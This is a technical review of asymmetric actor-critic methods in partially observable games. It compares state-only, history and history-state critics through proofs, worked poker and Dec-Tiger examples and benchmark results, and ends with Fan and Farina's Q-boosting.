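A history-state critic predicts 1 for the scout and 0.5 for the guesser, so its first-move signals are correct immediately and its later errors average zero. A history critic would give the same signals in this small game, so the example shows that the critic needs the history but doesn't show any benefit from adding the state.

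The policy doesn't recover as its behaviour changes. If it scouts with probability $p$, the state-only signal is $(1-p)(0.5\lambda - 0.1)$ for scouting and $-p(0.5\lambda - 0.1)$ for not scouting. The sign of each depends only on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 0.2, training lowers the scouting rate from any starting value until the policy stops scouting.

A λ of 0.95 looks safe here because the payoff comes only one move after the scouting. If it comes $k$ moves later and nothing else changes the forecast in between, the signal for scouting is $-0.05 + 0.25\lambda^k$. At λ = 0.95, this turns negative once the delay reaches 32 moves.

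A state-only critic may do better in a real game. In StarCraft, for example, the state contains the scouting unit's position and the units the player builds in response. Once the player starts building the right counter, the critic can raise its forecast. The delay that matters is therefore the time between the player learning something and acting on it in a way that shows in the state.

### Why a state alone has no proper value

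Baisero and Amato show that the problem is general and begins with the definition of a state's value. That value depends on how the policy will act from the state. Because the policy acts on its history, defining the value requires the probability of each possible history given the state. The rules of the game and the policy determine that probability at a particular step, such as the tenth. They don't determine it when no step is specified, because histories grow with every move and so have no long-run distribution.

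The scouting game without the move number has this problem. The states before and after the first move are then identical, but one is worth 0.7 and the other 0.75. The game doesn't determine how much weight each moment should get. A state-only critic still trains without an error, but Baisero and Amato point out that its target keeps shifting with the latest batch of games, even if it learns from actual results without bootstrapping.

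Adding the time step to the critic's input makes the value well defined. Baisero and Amato leave open whether it also removes the bias, and they expect such a critic to generalise poorly across time steps. The scouting example shows that bias can remain, because its critic received the move number and the timed state value after a scout is still 0.75, while the true value of the player's history is 1.

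Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try another fix. They weight each history by how often the policy reaches the state with that history, counting later visits less. This gives every state one value, but they prove that the value can still be wrong for the player's history, which can make the policy's update wrong.

The example is Dec-Tiger, a game in which two cooperating agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. The pair loses 2 points for listening, and each agent then hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The pair scores 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's, and −100 if they open different doors. In the example policy, both agents listen twice, then each opens whichever door seems safer, guessing if neither does.

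Opening the doors this way scores −12.175 on average, so the true value at the start is −16.175, including the penalty for two listens. The state-only value is −18.175. The agents listen on two of their three moves, but the state doesn't record how many times they have already listened. Under the state-only definition, every listen therefore has a two-in-three chance of leading to another, which gives an average of three listens instead of the actual two.

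The error grows as the agents learn more about where the tiger is. After both have heard it on the left twice, opening the right-hand door would earn 19.93 on average, but the state-only value of listening is still −18.175. That value is the same wherever the tiger is, so averaging it over the tiger's position does not remove the error.

### Bias without any memory, and the exceptions

The state value is well defined for a policy without memory, because the policy acts only on its latest observation, and the probability of each observation in a given state doesn't change over time. Baisero and Amato show that the state value can still be biased. In their example, a hidden state is good or bad for the whole game. The good state always shows a "good" signal, and the bad state shows "good" or "bad" at random. The player copies the signal and scores 1 every time it plays "good".

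After one "good" signal, the state is good with probability 2/3, so the weighted average of the two state values implies a score of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 on this move. But the player has just seen "good", so it will play "good" and score 1. The average is too low by 1/6, whatever the discount, because each state's value averages over all the signals the player might have seen in that state, including ones that contradict the one it saw.

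The general proof uses two histories that leave the player with the same beliefs about the state. In one of Baisero and Amato's mazes, for example, an agent can turn left four times or right four times and end up facing the same way with the same information. A policy with memory may still act differently afterwards, so the two histories can have different values. A state-only critic gives both the same average forecast because the possible states and their probabilities are identical, so when the values differ, the forecast is wrong for at least one history.

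Baisero and Amato also prove that a state value is unbiased when each observation fully determines the state and the policy uses only the latest observation. They argue that this explains the early success of state-only critics in robotics. The images that Pinto and colleagues used showed the whole workspace unobstructed. Games with hidden information can't meet the condition, though some may come close enough for a state-only critic to work.

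### Why history plus state is correct

The history determines how the player will act, and the state determines how the game will respond. With both inputs, the expected result is well defined at any time. Baisero and Amato prove that it averages to the correct value for the player's history:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\left[V(h, s)\right]$$

The average runs over the full states in the information set, weighted by their probability given the history.

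In Kuhn's toy poker, suppose a player holds the Queen and faces a bet. If the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy that includes bluffs, the opponent has the King three times in four and the Jack one time in four. Calling loses 2 chips against the King and wins 2 against the Jack, and folding loses 1. If the player calls a third of the time, the history-state value is −4/3 against the King and 0 against the Jack. The weighted average is −1, which is the correct value of holding the Queen at that point.

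The advantage of calling also averages to zero, as it should at an equilibrium where calling and folding are equally good. It is −2/3 when the opponent has the King and +2 when the opponent has the Jack, and these cancel when weighted by the cards' probabilities, 3/4 and 1/4. A single hand can push the policy either way, but the average update is zero.

The same averaging protects bootstrapping. Let $x$ be the critic's hidden input now, and let $h'$ and $x'$ be the history and hidden input after the action. Without a discount, the average one-step signal for action $a$ is

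$$\mathbb{E}\left[r + V(h', x') - V(h, x) \mid h, a\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r + V(h') \mid h, a\right] - V(h)$$

The right-hand side is the true advantage. $V(h', x')$ averages to $V(h')$ once the new history is fixed, and $V(h, x)$ averages to $V(h)$ because $x$ is independent of the action. The later one-step errors average to zero, so the result holds at every λ. With a state-only critic, the next-step term would be the average of $V(s')$, which need not equal $V(h')$.

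Lyu and colleagues extend the result to teams, using the combined history of all the agents.

These proofs assume that the critic's forecasts equal the true values, an assumption Lyu and colleagues call unrealistic. A trained network is only approximately right, so below λ = 1 a history-state critic's errors can still bias the update. But it lacks the built-in error of a state-only critic, which would remain even with unlimited training. At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so even a state-only critic adds no bias. Fan and Farina prove a similar guarantee at λ = 1 for a method whose critic estimates the value of individual actions, even when that critic is inaccurate.

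### The eight navigation tasks

Baisero and Amato tested the three critics on eight tasks in which an agent has to find something out, remember it and use it. The policy was always the same kind of recurrent network. They also ran two versions in which both the policy and the critic received only the last two or the last four actions and observations. These did badly on most tasks, which confirms that the tasks need memory. For each method on each task, they tried 45 combinations of training settings with 20 runs each, about 36,000 runs in total, and reported the best combination.

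In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent walks through corridors to a fork. One branch leads to heaven, which scores 1, and another to hell, which scores −1. The agent doesn't know which is which until it visits a priest at a third dead end. The right plan is to go to the priest, return to the fork and take the branch to heaven.

| Task | History critic | State-only critic | History-state critic |
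|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two sizes) | fails | fails | learns the task |
| Shopping (two sizes): find out where an item is, then buy it | learns | slow, settles on a worse policy | best |
| Car-Flag: drive to the good flag after finding out which it is | fails | learns | learns |
| Cleaner: two robots cover a maze | learns | learns, then collapses | learns |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (two sizes): match an exit to a beacon's colour | learns | fails | learns |

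Only the history-state critic learned Heaven-Hell at all, and on every other task it roughly matched or beat the better of the other two critics.

To find out why, Baisero and Amato recorded each critic's forecasts throughout training for four situations in the larger Heaven-Hell task. In all four, the agent was at the fork. The situations differed in whether heaven was on the left or right and whether the agent had already visited the priest.

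The state-only critic had to give the same forecast before and after the visit, because the agent's position and heaven's position were the same. The history critic couldn't distinguish heaven on the left from heaven on the right before the visit. The history-state critic could give a different forecast for each of the four cases, and it gave higher forecasts to the two after the visit.

The trip to the priest gets its credit through the critic's one-step errors. The agent leaves the fork, visits the priest and returns to the fork. There are no rewards on the trip, so, discounting aside, these errors add up to the change in the critic's forecast between leaving the fork and returning. For a state-only critic the change is zero, and the task's discount of 0.99 makes the total slightly negative whenever the forecasts are positive. For the history-state critic, the total is the value of knowing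 where heaven is.

The history critic is theoretically correct but still failed on Heaven-Hell, which Baisero and Amato attribute to the difficulty of learning a useful summary of the history. A learning signal that is correct on average therefore doesn't guarantee that training succeeds.

The experiments updated the policy using only the one-step error (λ = 0), which exposed the update to the state-only critic's bias as much as possible. In the scouting example, this setting gives the wrong sign. A state-only critic with λ = 0.95 might have done better on the same tasks. Baisero and Amato also didn't test a state-only critic that receives the time step, so the results can't separate the damage caused by a shifting target from that caused by bias. The state-only critic's success on Car-Flag, which has nearly the same structure as Heaven-Hell, shows that the bias doesn't always prevent learning.

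The eight tasks test whether a critic can teach an agent to gather information, but none has an opponent, so they can't show how exploitable the resulting policy would be in a game.

### Critics that receive only part of the state

A training program may not have the full state, or the designer may not want to use all of it. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) prove that the average update stays correct when the critic receives the history together with any signal that depends on the current state, even if that signal is noisy, incomplete or useless. The averaging argument above still applies because it requires only that the critic also receive the history, not that $x$ be the whole state.

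The result applies to a critic like AlphaStar's, which received the opponent's observations but not the opponent's memory, as long as the critic's other input captures the player's history.

It also covers an unusual signal, the move an oracle would make in the current state. Imitating an oracle can distort a policy, as with the Queen in Kuhn's poker. If only the critic receives the oracle's move, it helps the critic forecast, and the policy still learns from the results of its own actions.

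Ebi and colleagues tested the design on twelve tasks with 20 runs each. Six came from Baisero and Amato's set and six from POPGym, a collection of tasks that require memory. On Heaven-Hell-3, the smaller Heaven-Hell task, the critic with a partial signal did much better than the history critic and the state-only critic, and slightly worse than the full history-state critic. It beat the full history-state critic on Car-Flag and the two Memory-Four-Rooms tasks.

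In Concentration, a card-matching game, the critic that saw the full state struggled to learn. Ebi and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant details in its input. But for the POPGym tasks they show their method only with its best-performing signal, which biases that comparison in its favour.

Every such signal is safe on average, so the designer's remaining problem is to find a useful one. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests. The first, which can be run before training, removes from the game's results whatever the history and action already predict, then checks whether the signal is related to what is left. The second trains critics with and without the signal and compares their prediction errors.

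They tried both tests on an artificial task whose state had five features. The policy could see the first two, while almost all of the reward depended on the fourth and fifth. Both tests picked out the signals that included those two features. The total score over training was about 106,000 with a history critic, 119,000 with a critic that saw all five features, and 123,000 with one that saw every feature except the irrelevant third. The spread across the ten runs was 16,000 to 18,000, so the evidence that leaving out the third feature helped is weak.

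### Reusing the policy's memory

The history-state critic must summarise the history, usually with a second recurrent network alongside the policy's. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) show in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that this second network is unnecessary when the critic has the full state. Their memory-state critic receives the state and the policy's memory, meaning the numbers the policy's recurrent network carries from one step to the next.

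A policy's memory is a lossy record of the history, so it may seem too little. The proof follows the game forward one step at a time:

1. The policy's next action depends on the history only through its memory.
2. The next state depends only on the current state and that action.
3. The next observation depends only on the next state.
4. The new memory depends only on the old memory, the action and the new observation.

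Repeating the steps gives the probabilities of the whole future from the current state and memory. Anything the memory has lost can no longer affect what the player does, and the state contains everything that will affect the game. The memory-state value therefore equals the history-state value, and the update stays correct.

The argument requires the critic to receive the state as well as the memory. Two histories that leave the same memory might have led to different states, and a critic given only the memory could not distinguish those states.

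Louette and colleagues also stop the critic's errors from updating the policy's recurrent network. Otherwise the network would learn to store information that helps both the critic predict and the policy act, which can destabilise training.

One test of the design used a simulated drone that has ten seconds to get within 20 centimetres of another drone. The pursuer sees through a small onboard camera. The critic also receives the exact state of both drones and the identity of the evader's strategy, which is one of four fixed behaviours. One arena was open, and the other had a wall, with a gap in it, that could hide the evader. Each of four critics was run 20 times, for about 51 million steps per run.

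In both arenas, the memory-state critic matched or beat the history-state critic's final score in fewer steps. In the open arena, the history-state critic levelled off at a lower score and varied much more between runs. Louette and colleagues attribute this to the extra network it has to train. A policy trained with a critic that saw only the state and the latest observation and action never learned to catch the evader.

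The state-only critic matched the memory-state critic in the open arena and was only slightly worse with the wall, a much smaller penalty than on Heaven-Hell. One reason may be that the pursuer seldom has to give anything up to gather information, since looking for the evader is part of chasing it. Another may be the λ of 0.95 used for the drones. The experiment didn't vary either factor on its own, so its results don't show which matters more.

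Louette and colleagues note that their result doesn't directly apply when the opponent is a learned policy with its own memory, which is the normal case in self-play. The opponent's next move depends on both its memory and the drones' positions, so step 2 of the proof fails if the critic's state leaves that memory out. The simulator also stores the opponent's memory, so a designer could add it to the critic's input. All four steps of the proof would then hold, as long as the opponent's weights stay fixed while the program collects a batch of games.

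Agents that copy AlphaStar often give the critic a partial summary of the opponent, along with the policy's own memory in place of the full history. TStarBot-X's critic is close to this design. The proofs by Ebi and colleagues and by Louette and colleagues don't cover this combination, because Ebi and colleagues assume the full history, and Louette and colleagues assume the full state.

If a player's raid destroys a building that the player can't see, and neither the policy's memory nor the critic's summary of the opponent records the loss, the critic's forecast doesn't change and the one-step signal gives the raid no credit. A critic with the full history would at least have a record of the raid, and one with the full state would have the information that the building was gone.

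## What the hidden information buys, and what it costs

A critic that receives the player's history together with hidden information gives the right policy update on average, but individual updates vary around that average, and the higher this variance, the more games training needs. Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar's critic the opponent's observations to lower the variance. Lyu and colleagues prove that a critic with more information produces policy updates with equal or higher variance. The two claims seem to conflict, but both can be right because they compare the informed critic with different alternatives.

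### One hand of poker, three estimates

A player holds the Queen in Kuhn's toy poker. In this version, the opponent always bets and is equally likely to hold the King or the Jack. Calling wins or loses 2 chips, and folding loses 1. Calling is worth 0 on average and folding −1, so the player, who currently calls half the time, should call more.

The policy network produces one number for this hand, the call logit, and raising it raises the chance of a call. To estimate the gradient for that number, the training program multiplies the estimated advantage by 0.5 after a call and by −0.5 after a fold. The true gradient is 0.25. The program can get the advantage in three ways:

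- Subtract a blind baseline from the sampled result. A critic that doesn't receive the opponent's card predicts −0.5, the average result with the Queen.
- Use an exact full-state critic, which predicts 0.5 against the Jack and −1.5 against the King.
- Use the exact advantage for the information set, which is +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding whatever the opponent holds.

| Opponent's card and player's action | Blind baseline | Full-state critic | Information-set advantage |
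|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, call | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Jack, fold | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| King, call | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| King, fold | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. The program needs 200 hands with the blind baseline and 100 with the full-state critic to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.05. With the information-set advantage, one hand gives the exact answer.

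Vinyals and colleagues in effect compare the first two columns. They use a noisy sampled result in either case and want a better baseline to subtract from it. Lyu and colleagues compare the last two columns, where both critics are exact and no sampled result is used. The full-state critic does better than a noisy result with a blind baseline, but worse than an exact blind critic.

The first comparison can also reverse. If the player calls 90% of the time, the three variances become 0.094, 0.320 and 0.058, so the full-state critic has more than three times the variance of the blind baseline. Folding loses 1 chip against either card, so the result of a fold contains no card luck to remove. The full-state critic still predicts 1.7 against the Jack and −1.9 against the King, and subtracting those predictions adds card luck to the estimate. In this hand the two methods tie when the player calls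 two-thirds of the time, and the blind baseline is better above that rate. In StarCraft, few moves make the result independent of what the opponent has, so the full-state critic probably has the lower variance in most cases, but no theorem guarantees it.

### Why the better-informed critic gives noisier updates

The proof by Lyu and colleagues fixes what the player knows and does, then lets the hidden state vary. For a single weight of the policy network, and leaving out a constant factor, the extra variance of the history-state critic is

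$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_{s \mid h}\big(Q(h,s,a)\big)\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid h)}{\partial \theta}\right)^2\right]$$

where $Q(h,s,a)$ is the expected result after action $a$. Neither factor can be negative, so the extra variance can't be either. The same formula holds with advantages in place of $Q$. In the poker hand, the full-state advantage of either action varies between the two cards with a variance of 1, and the squared derivative is 0.25, which gives the 0.25 in the table.

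For teams, this means the history-state critic has the highest variance, followed by a critic with all the agents' histories, and then a critic with only one agent's own history. State-only critics are worse still in theory, because they can be biased, and even when their bias is zero, their variance is at least as high as that of the critic with all the histories.

The result surprises people because an informed critic predicts much more steadily. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two agents who make breakfast. Cereal with milk scores 3, pickles with vodka score 1, and the other two combinations score 0. A critic that receives both choices learns these values after a few tries. A critic that receives only the first agent's choice has to average over the second's, so if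 the second agent picks at random, cereal is worth 1.5 and pickles 0.5. Once both critics have finished learning, the first agent's updates for cereal use either 3 or 0 with the informed critic, depending on the partner's choice, and always 1.5 with the other critic.

Training has to average over the opponent's hidden information. This happens as the critic learns if the critic can't see that information, and in the policy's updates if it can.

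The blind critic's estimate has zero variance, but it is the hardest to learn. Against the Jack, a call always wins 2, so a full-state critic can learn that value from one call. A blind critic has to average wins and losses of 2, and after 100 calls its estimate is still typically off by 0.2. The blind critic's training targets are also noisier. With a calling rate of one half, the result has a variance of 2.25 for a critic given only the Queen, and an average variance of 1.25 for one also given the opponent's card. Ebi and colleagues point out that any hidden signal can lower the average variance of the critic's targets or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

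The blind critic's target also changes during self-play. If the opponent starts checking with the Jack, a bet is more likely to come from the King, so the value of calling with the Queen falls, even though the value of calling against a known Jack is still 2. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of critic as a trade-off between errors in the critic and noise in the policy's updates.

### Why the state makes learning easier

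Baisero and Amato explain the benefit by treating the state as a feature of the history. The history already determines how likely each state is, so a perfect history critic would gain nothing from also receiving the state. A real network has to find the useful facts in a long record of observations, and the state provides them directly. In Heaven-Hell, for example, the state contains the position of heaven, which a history critic has to recover from one earlier observation. This is an intuition about neural networks, and it gives no estimate of how much faster learning should be.

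Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, give a more precise account. They study a policy that acts on a memory $z$, such as the last few observations, and compare a critic that receives only the memory with one that also receives the full state. For the memory-only critic, the average error after a given amount of training is at most the sum of four terms:

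- a learning error, which shrinks with the fourth root of the number of critic updates
- an approximation error, because the critic may be unable to represent the true values
- a shift error, because the situations used for bootstrapping differ from the ones the critic trains on
- an aliasing error, because the memory may confuse histories that call for different beliefs about the state.

The critic with the state has only the first three. The fourth is

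$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{km}\,\big\|\hat{b}_{km}-b_{km}\big\|_{\text{TV}}\right]\right\|$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, $m$ is the number of steps before the critic bootstraps, $b$ is the probability of each state given the whole history, and $\hat{b}$ is the same probability given only the memory. The inner distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $b$ and $\hat{b}$ give to any event. Suppose a player saw an enemy airfield ten minutes ago and the memory no longer contains it. If enemy aircraft are 90% likely given the history but 50% likely given only the memory, the distance is 0.4.

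The aliasing error comes from bootstrapping, in which a critic learns from its own later predictions. A critic that sees only the memory settles on wrong values even with unlimited data, because the memory alone doesn't determine what is likely to happen next. In the proof by Louette and colleagues, the aliasing term disappears when the critic also sees the state, since the two together do determine what is likely to happen next.

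A second bound covers the policy. As in the first, giving the critic the state removes a term for the memory's wrong beliefs, but another term can grow. The policy's update comes from fitting the advantages with features that depend only on the memory and the action, so the fit can't capture how the advantages change with the hidden state. In the poker hand, the best fit leaves an error of 0 for the information-set advantages and 1 for the full-state ones. The best-fitting update is the same in both cases, so this term is another measure of the card noise.

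The analysis rests on strong assumptions. The critic is linear in fixed features, the rule that updates the memory is fixed in advance instead of learned, and the program can draw situations from exactly the right distribution. Every policy during training must also have some chance of reaching any situation the best policy would reach. There is one agent and no opponent. The bounds are loose upper limits. With a discount of 0.99, one-step bootstrapping and a constant distance of 0.01, the aliasing term is 200, while no policy in this setting can earn more than 100. The bounds therefore identify a source of error that giving the critic the state removes, but they don't predict its size.

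Aliasing could have affected AlphaStar. Without the opponent's observations, its critic depended on the policy's LSTM, a lossy memory of games that last thousands of steps. The drop from 82% to 22% is consistent with serious aliasing, but noisier targets would also cause a drop, and no experiment has separated the two effects.

### When the plain method needs too many games

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard method can need a super-polynomial number of training games, meaning the number grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. This applies even to the correct version, whose history-state critic removes the error term.

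The argument infers how many games the plain method needs from how much computation the problem requires. In each round the method plays a batch of games, does a small amount of arithmetic for every move, and updates the policy only in the situations those games reached, so its total computing time is roughly proportional to the number of moves it plays. If finding a good policy for some class of problems takes super-polynomial computing time, the method must also play super-polynomially many games, however good its critic is.

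The lower bound depends on what Cai and colleagues call "standard hardness assumptions", which are unproved beliefs about which problems take a long time to solve. The link between games and computing work holds even if those assumptions are false.

Their remedy is to do more computing per game. In each round the program updates the policy for every possible content of a short memory $z$, whether or not a game has just reached it:

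$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\,\exp\!\left(\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\big[Q(z,s,a)\big]\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $b(z)$ is the learned probability of each hidden state given the memory. The average inside the exponential matters most here. In the poker hand, the critic values a call at 2 against the Jack and −2 against the King. Weighting the two equally gives 0, compared with −1 for folding. With a step size of 0.4, the calling rate goes from 50% to about 60% whichever card the opponent happened to hold. The belief turns the values in the full-state column into those of the information-set column, and the card noise disappears.

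The program learns the belief using the simulator's hidden state. It explores as much of the game as possible with policies that receive the full state, counts how often each state follows another and what a player observes in each, and computes the belief from these counts. States that it almost never reaches would make the estimates less accurate, so it removes them and reassigns their probability to other states.

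Cai and colleagues prove that this method needs only polynomially many games, but its computing time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like $n^{\log n}$. Earlier methods that didn't use the hidden information needed both quasi-polynomial computing time and quasi-polynomially many games.

Cai and colleagues ran small tests on randomly generated problems with two or three hidden states. In one ten-step problem, the belief-weighted method scored 7.10 and the plain one 6.41, with spreads of 0.48 and 0.91. In a five-step version, the scores were 3.32 and 3.25, which is no real difference. They say that scaling the method to deep learning benchmarks would take considerable engineering.

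Two conditions prevent the guarantee from applying to games like poker. The first, observability, requires that different beliefs about the hidden state lead to measurably different predictions about what the player will observe. Against an opponent who always bets, a player holding the Queen observes the same thing whether the hidden card is the King or the Jack, so this hand fails the condition.

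The second condition appears in their extension to several players, where the method finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. The players must share enough information that beliefs about the hidden facts don't depend on anyone's strategy. Poker fails this condition as soon as the opponent stops betting every hand. If the opponent bets every King and one Jack in three, a bet comes from a King three times in four. If the opponent then bluffs more, that fraction falls, and a belief learned against the earlier strategy would be wrong.

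### Choosing which hidden signal to use

When the full state is unavailable or contains too much information, the two tests by Ebi and colleagues can help a designer pick a signal for the critic. The first test needs only recorded games, which a random policy can generate, and has five steps.

1. A recurrent network condenses each history into a short list of numbers.
2. A regression model predicts the result from that list and the action, and another model predicts the hidden signal from the same inputs.
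3. The program subtracts both predictions, which leaves the part of the result and the part of the signal that the history and action don't explain.
4. It measures how strongly the two leftovers depend on each other, with a statistic that also detects curved relationships.
5. It shuffles the leftover results between whole games 1,000 times and counts how often a shuffled set shows a dependence as strong as the real one.

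The share of such shuffles is the p-value, and a small p-value indicates that the signal carries information the history lacks. In the poker hand, the opponent's card determines whether the leftover result of a call is +2 or −2, so the card would easily pass this test.

The second test compares the prediction errors of critics trained with and without the signal. It took 2,500 games, while the first took 250.

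Ebi and colleagues tried every combination of hidden features on their artificial task, which has five features. The policy receives the first two, and the fourth and fifth matter most. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Features the critic receives beyond the policy's | First test, p-value | Second test, p-value | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.44 | 0.80 | 107,000 |
| third | 0.17 | 0.40 | 108,000 |
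| fourth | 0.12 | 0.04 | 108,000 |
| fifth | 0.19 | 0.23 | 110,000 |
| third and fourth | 0.07 | 0.01 | 107,000 |
| third and fifth | 0.11 | 0.12 | 111,000 |
| fourth and fifth | 0.04 | 0.003 | 123,000 |
| all three | 0.04 | 0.07 | 119,000 |

With the usual cutoff of 0.05, the first test selects exactly the two rows with the highest scores. The second test ranks the best signal first, but it also accepts two signals that didn't raise the score (the fourth feature alone, and the third and fourth together) and narrowly rejects the full state, which did raise it. Both the p-values and the scores varied a lot between runs. The ranking is encouraging, but it comes from a single small problem that Ebi and colleagues designed to have a known answer.

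The first test can also miss things because it covers only situations reached in the recorded games. A random StarCraft player would hardly ever reach a battle in which the enemy's hidden reserves mattered. Both tests measure how well a signal predicts results, which isn't quite the same as how well it helps train a policy. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, a signal that strongly changes the predicted result also leaves more card luck in the policy's updates. Ebi and colleagues list direct effects on the policy as future work.

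### What happened in practice

Lyu and colleagues compared the critics on a wide range of cooperative tasks, mostly with 20 runs per method. On most tasks, a critic given all the agents' histories performed about as well as one given a single agent's own history. Where they differed, the critic with more information usually did worse, which the two papers attribute to noisier updates.

In Dec-Tiger, agents trained with the critic that received both histories stopped listening for the tiger. Instead, they both opened the same prearranged door on the first move, which avoids the penalty for opening different doors but finds the safe one only by luck. Agents with separate critics did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates that kept changing each agent's policy, so its partner could never rely on it. In a maze where two agents should split up to clean more ground, the informed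 critic led both down the same path. In a game of catching a moving target, the informed critic fell further behind as the grid grew to 12 by 12 and there were more possible observations to average over.

Giving the critic hidden information also failed to help agents coordinate in the 2021 experiments. In the Climb Game, two agents each pick one of three options. They score 11 if both pick the first, but −30 if one picks the first and the other the second. An informed critic quickly learns that the best pair scores 11, but while the partner still picks at random, the first option averages about −6, and the policy update follows that average. Agents trained with either critic ended up on the third option, which scores 5. With exact values, a critic that sees hidden information gives the same average update as one that doesn't, so it can be expected to reduce the number of games needed or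 make training more reliable, but not to lead to a better final policy.

State-only critics had mixed results. They did best in most of the small StarCraft benchmark battles, where distant units rarely affect what a unit should do and there is little to remember. In a box-pushing task that offers 10 points at a near target and 100 at a far one, agents trained with a history-only or history-state critic earned 10. Those trained with the state-only critic earned 100, apparently because its bias happened to push them out of the safe habit. In a predator-and-prey task, that bias seems to have hurt the state-only critic, and the history-state critic did clearly better than critics that received only the state or only the histories.

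The history-state critic has the highest variance in theory, but across these tasks it usually matched the others, and it tended to do better on the harder ones, where agents had to remember what they had seen. Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the first choice for an unfamiliar task because its updates are unbiased and the state makes its values easier to learn. If a simulator with the full state isn't available, they recommend separate critics that use each agent's own history. All of their tasks are cooperative, so agents have no reason to look for weaknesses in a partner's play, and the experiments don't measure how exploitable the resulting policies would be.

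## Turning full-information values into updates in self-play

Even a critic that receives both players' information and values every full state exactly can produce noisy updates. Some of the noise is the card luck that Lyu and colleagues describe, and the rest comes from the players' future moves. The noise from future moves persists throughout self-play because good players in these games keep randomising.

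### Noise that a perfect critic leaves behind

Fan and Farina use the game of matching pennies to explain the problem. One player, the matcher, secretly lays a coin heads or tails up, and the opponent then lays another. The matcher scores 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ. If the opponent could see the matcher's coin, they would always lay the other face, so the rest of the game would be predictable. But the opponent can't see it and has to choose at random, because the matcher could exploit any habit.

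Suppose both players choose each face half the time and the critic is perfect. The game's value to the matcher is 0 at the start and still 0 after the matcher lays heads, so the one-step error for that move is 0, which is the correct advantage. The opponent then lays a coin, and the value changes to 1 or −1. GAE with λ = 1 adds this change to the matcher's advantage estimate, so the estimate for laying heads is 1 in half the games and −1 in the other half.

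In a game without an opponent, an agent's randomness is mostly exploration, and it decreases as the agent settles on good moves. But the equilibrium of matching pennies is random, so the randomness is as large at the end of training as at the beginning.

Heads and tails are equally good for the opponent on average over the coins the matcher might have laid, but in any one full state, one wins and the other loses. A full-state critic values the actual state, so its forecast changes whenever a player makes a random choice of this kind. The choice between calling and folding with the Queen in Kuhn's poker works the same way.

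With an exact critic, the later one-step errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Suppose each of 99 later moves contributes variance σ². The estimate for the current move has variance 99σ² at λ = 1 and about 9σ² at λ = 0.95. At λ = 0 this variance disappears, but any errors in the critic affect the estimate in full.

### Q-boosting

As a replacement, Fan and Farina propose Q-boosting, which uses a critic that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of each action $a$ in a full state $s$.

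1. Average the critic's action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, to get the value of the state:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

2. Take $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ as a first estimate of the advantage.
3. For this move and every later one, calculate how far the critic's value for the chosen action was from what came next:

$$\delta^+_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

4. Add these corrections to the first estimate, shrinking each by a further factor of λ:

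$$\hat{A}_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) + \delta^+_t + \lambda\,\delta^+_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta^+_{t+2} + \dots$$

Q-boosting's correction differs from GAE's one-step error only in using $Q(s_t,a_t)$ instead of $V(s_t)$ at the end of step 3. When the opponent in matching pennies lays a matching coin, a perfect critic already values the matcher's action at 1, so the correction is 1 − 1 = 0. The matcher's estimate is exactly 0 in every game. The correction contains only the critic's mistakes, whereas GAE's error also includes the luck of the action choice. The critic's training target is $Q(s_t,a_t)$ plus the weighted sum of the same corrections.

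The sum covers every turn, including the opponent's, as well as card deals, which Fan and Farina treat as the moves of an extra player with fixed probabilities. Q-boosting therefore averages out the luck of cards still to come. With an exact critic, though, its estimate is the full-state advantage, which does not average over the cards the opponent already holds, so the noise in Lyu and colleagues' formula remains.

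To see what the corrections do, suppose the critic makes two errors. It values laying heads at 0.2 instead of 0 and, once the matcher has laid heads, values a matching coin at 0.8 instead of 1. The starting state then has a value of 0.1, and the state after heads has a value of −0.1. The first estimate for heads is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the correction for that move is −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3. The correction for the opponent's move is 0.2 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. At λ = 1, the estimate for heads is 0 or −0.2, which averages −0.1. The estimate for tails is also −0.1, so the average update correctly favours neither face. At λ = 0.95, the average for heads becomes −0.105, which wrongly pushes the policy slightly toward tails.

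The theorem covers both situations. At λ = 1 the average update is correct for any critic, however bad, as long as the games come from the current policy. For any λ above 0, Q-boosting has a smaller mean squared error than GAE with a perfect state-value critic, provided two conditions hold. Some later state that the players can reach must offer actions of unequal value that the policy mixes between, and the critic's largest error must be small enough. A sufficient limit on that error is

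$$\frac{\sqrt{\Gamma}}{2\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{L-1})}$$

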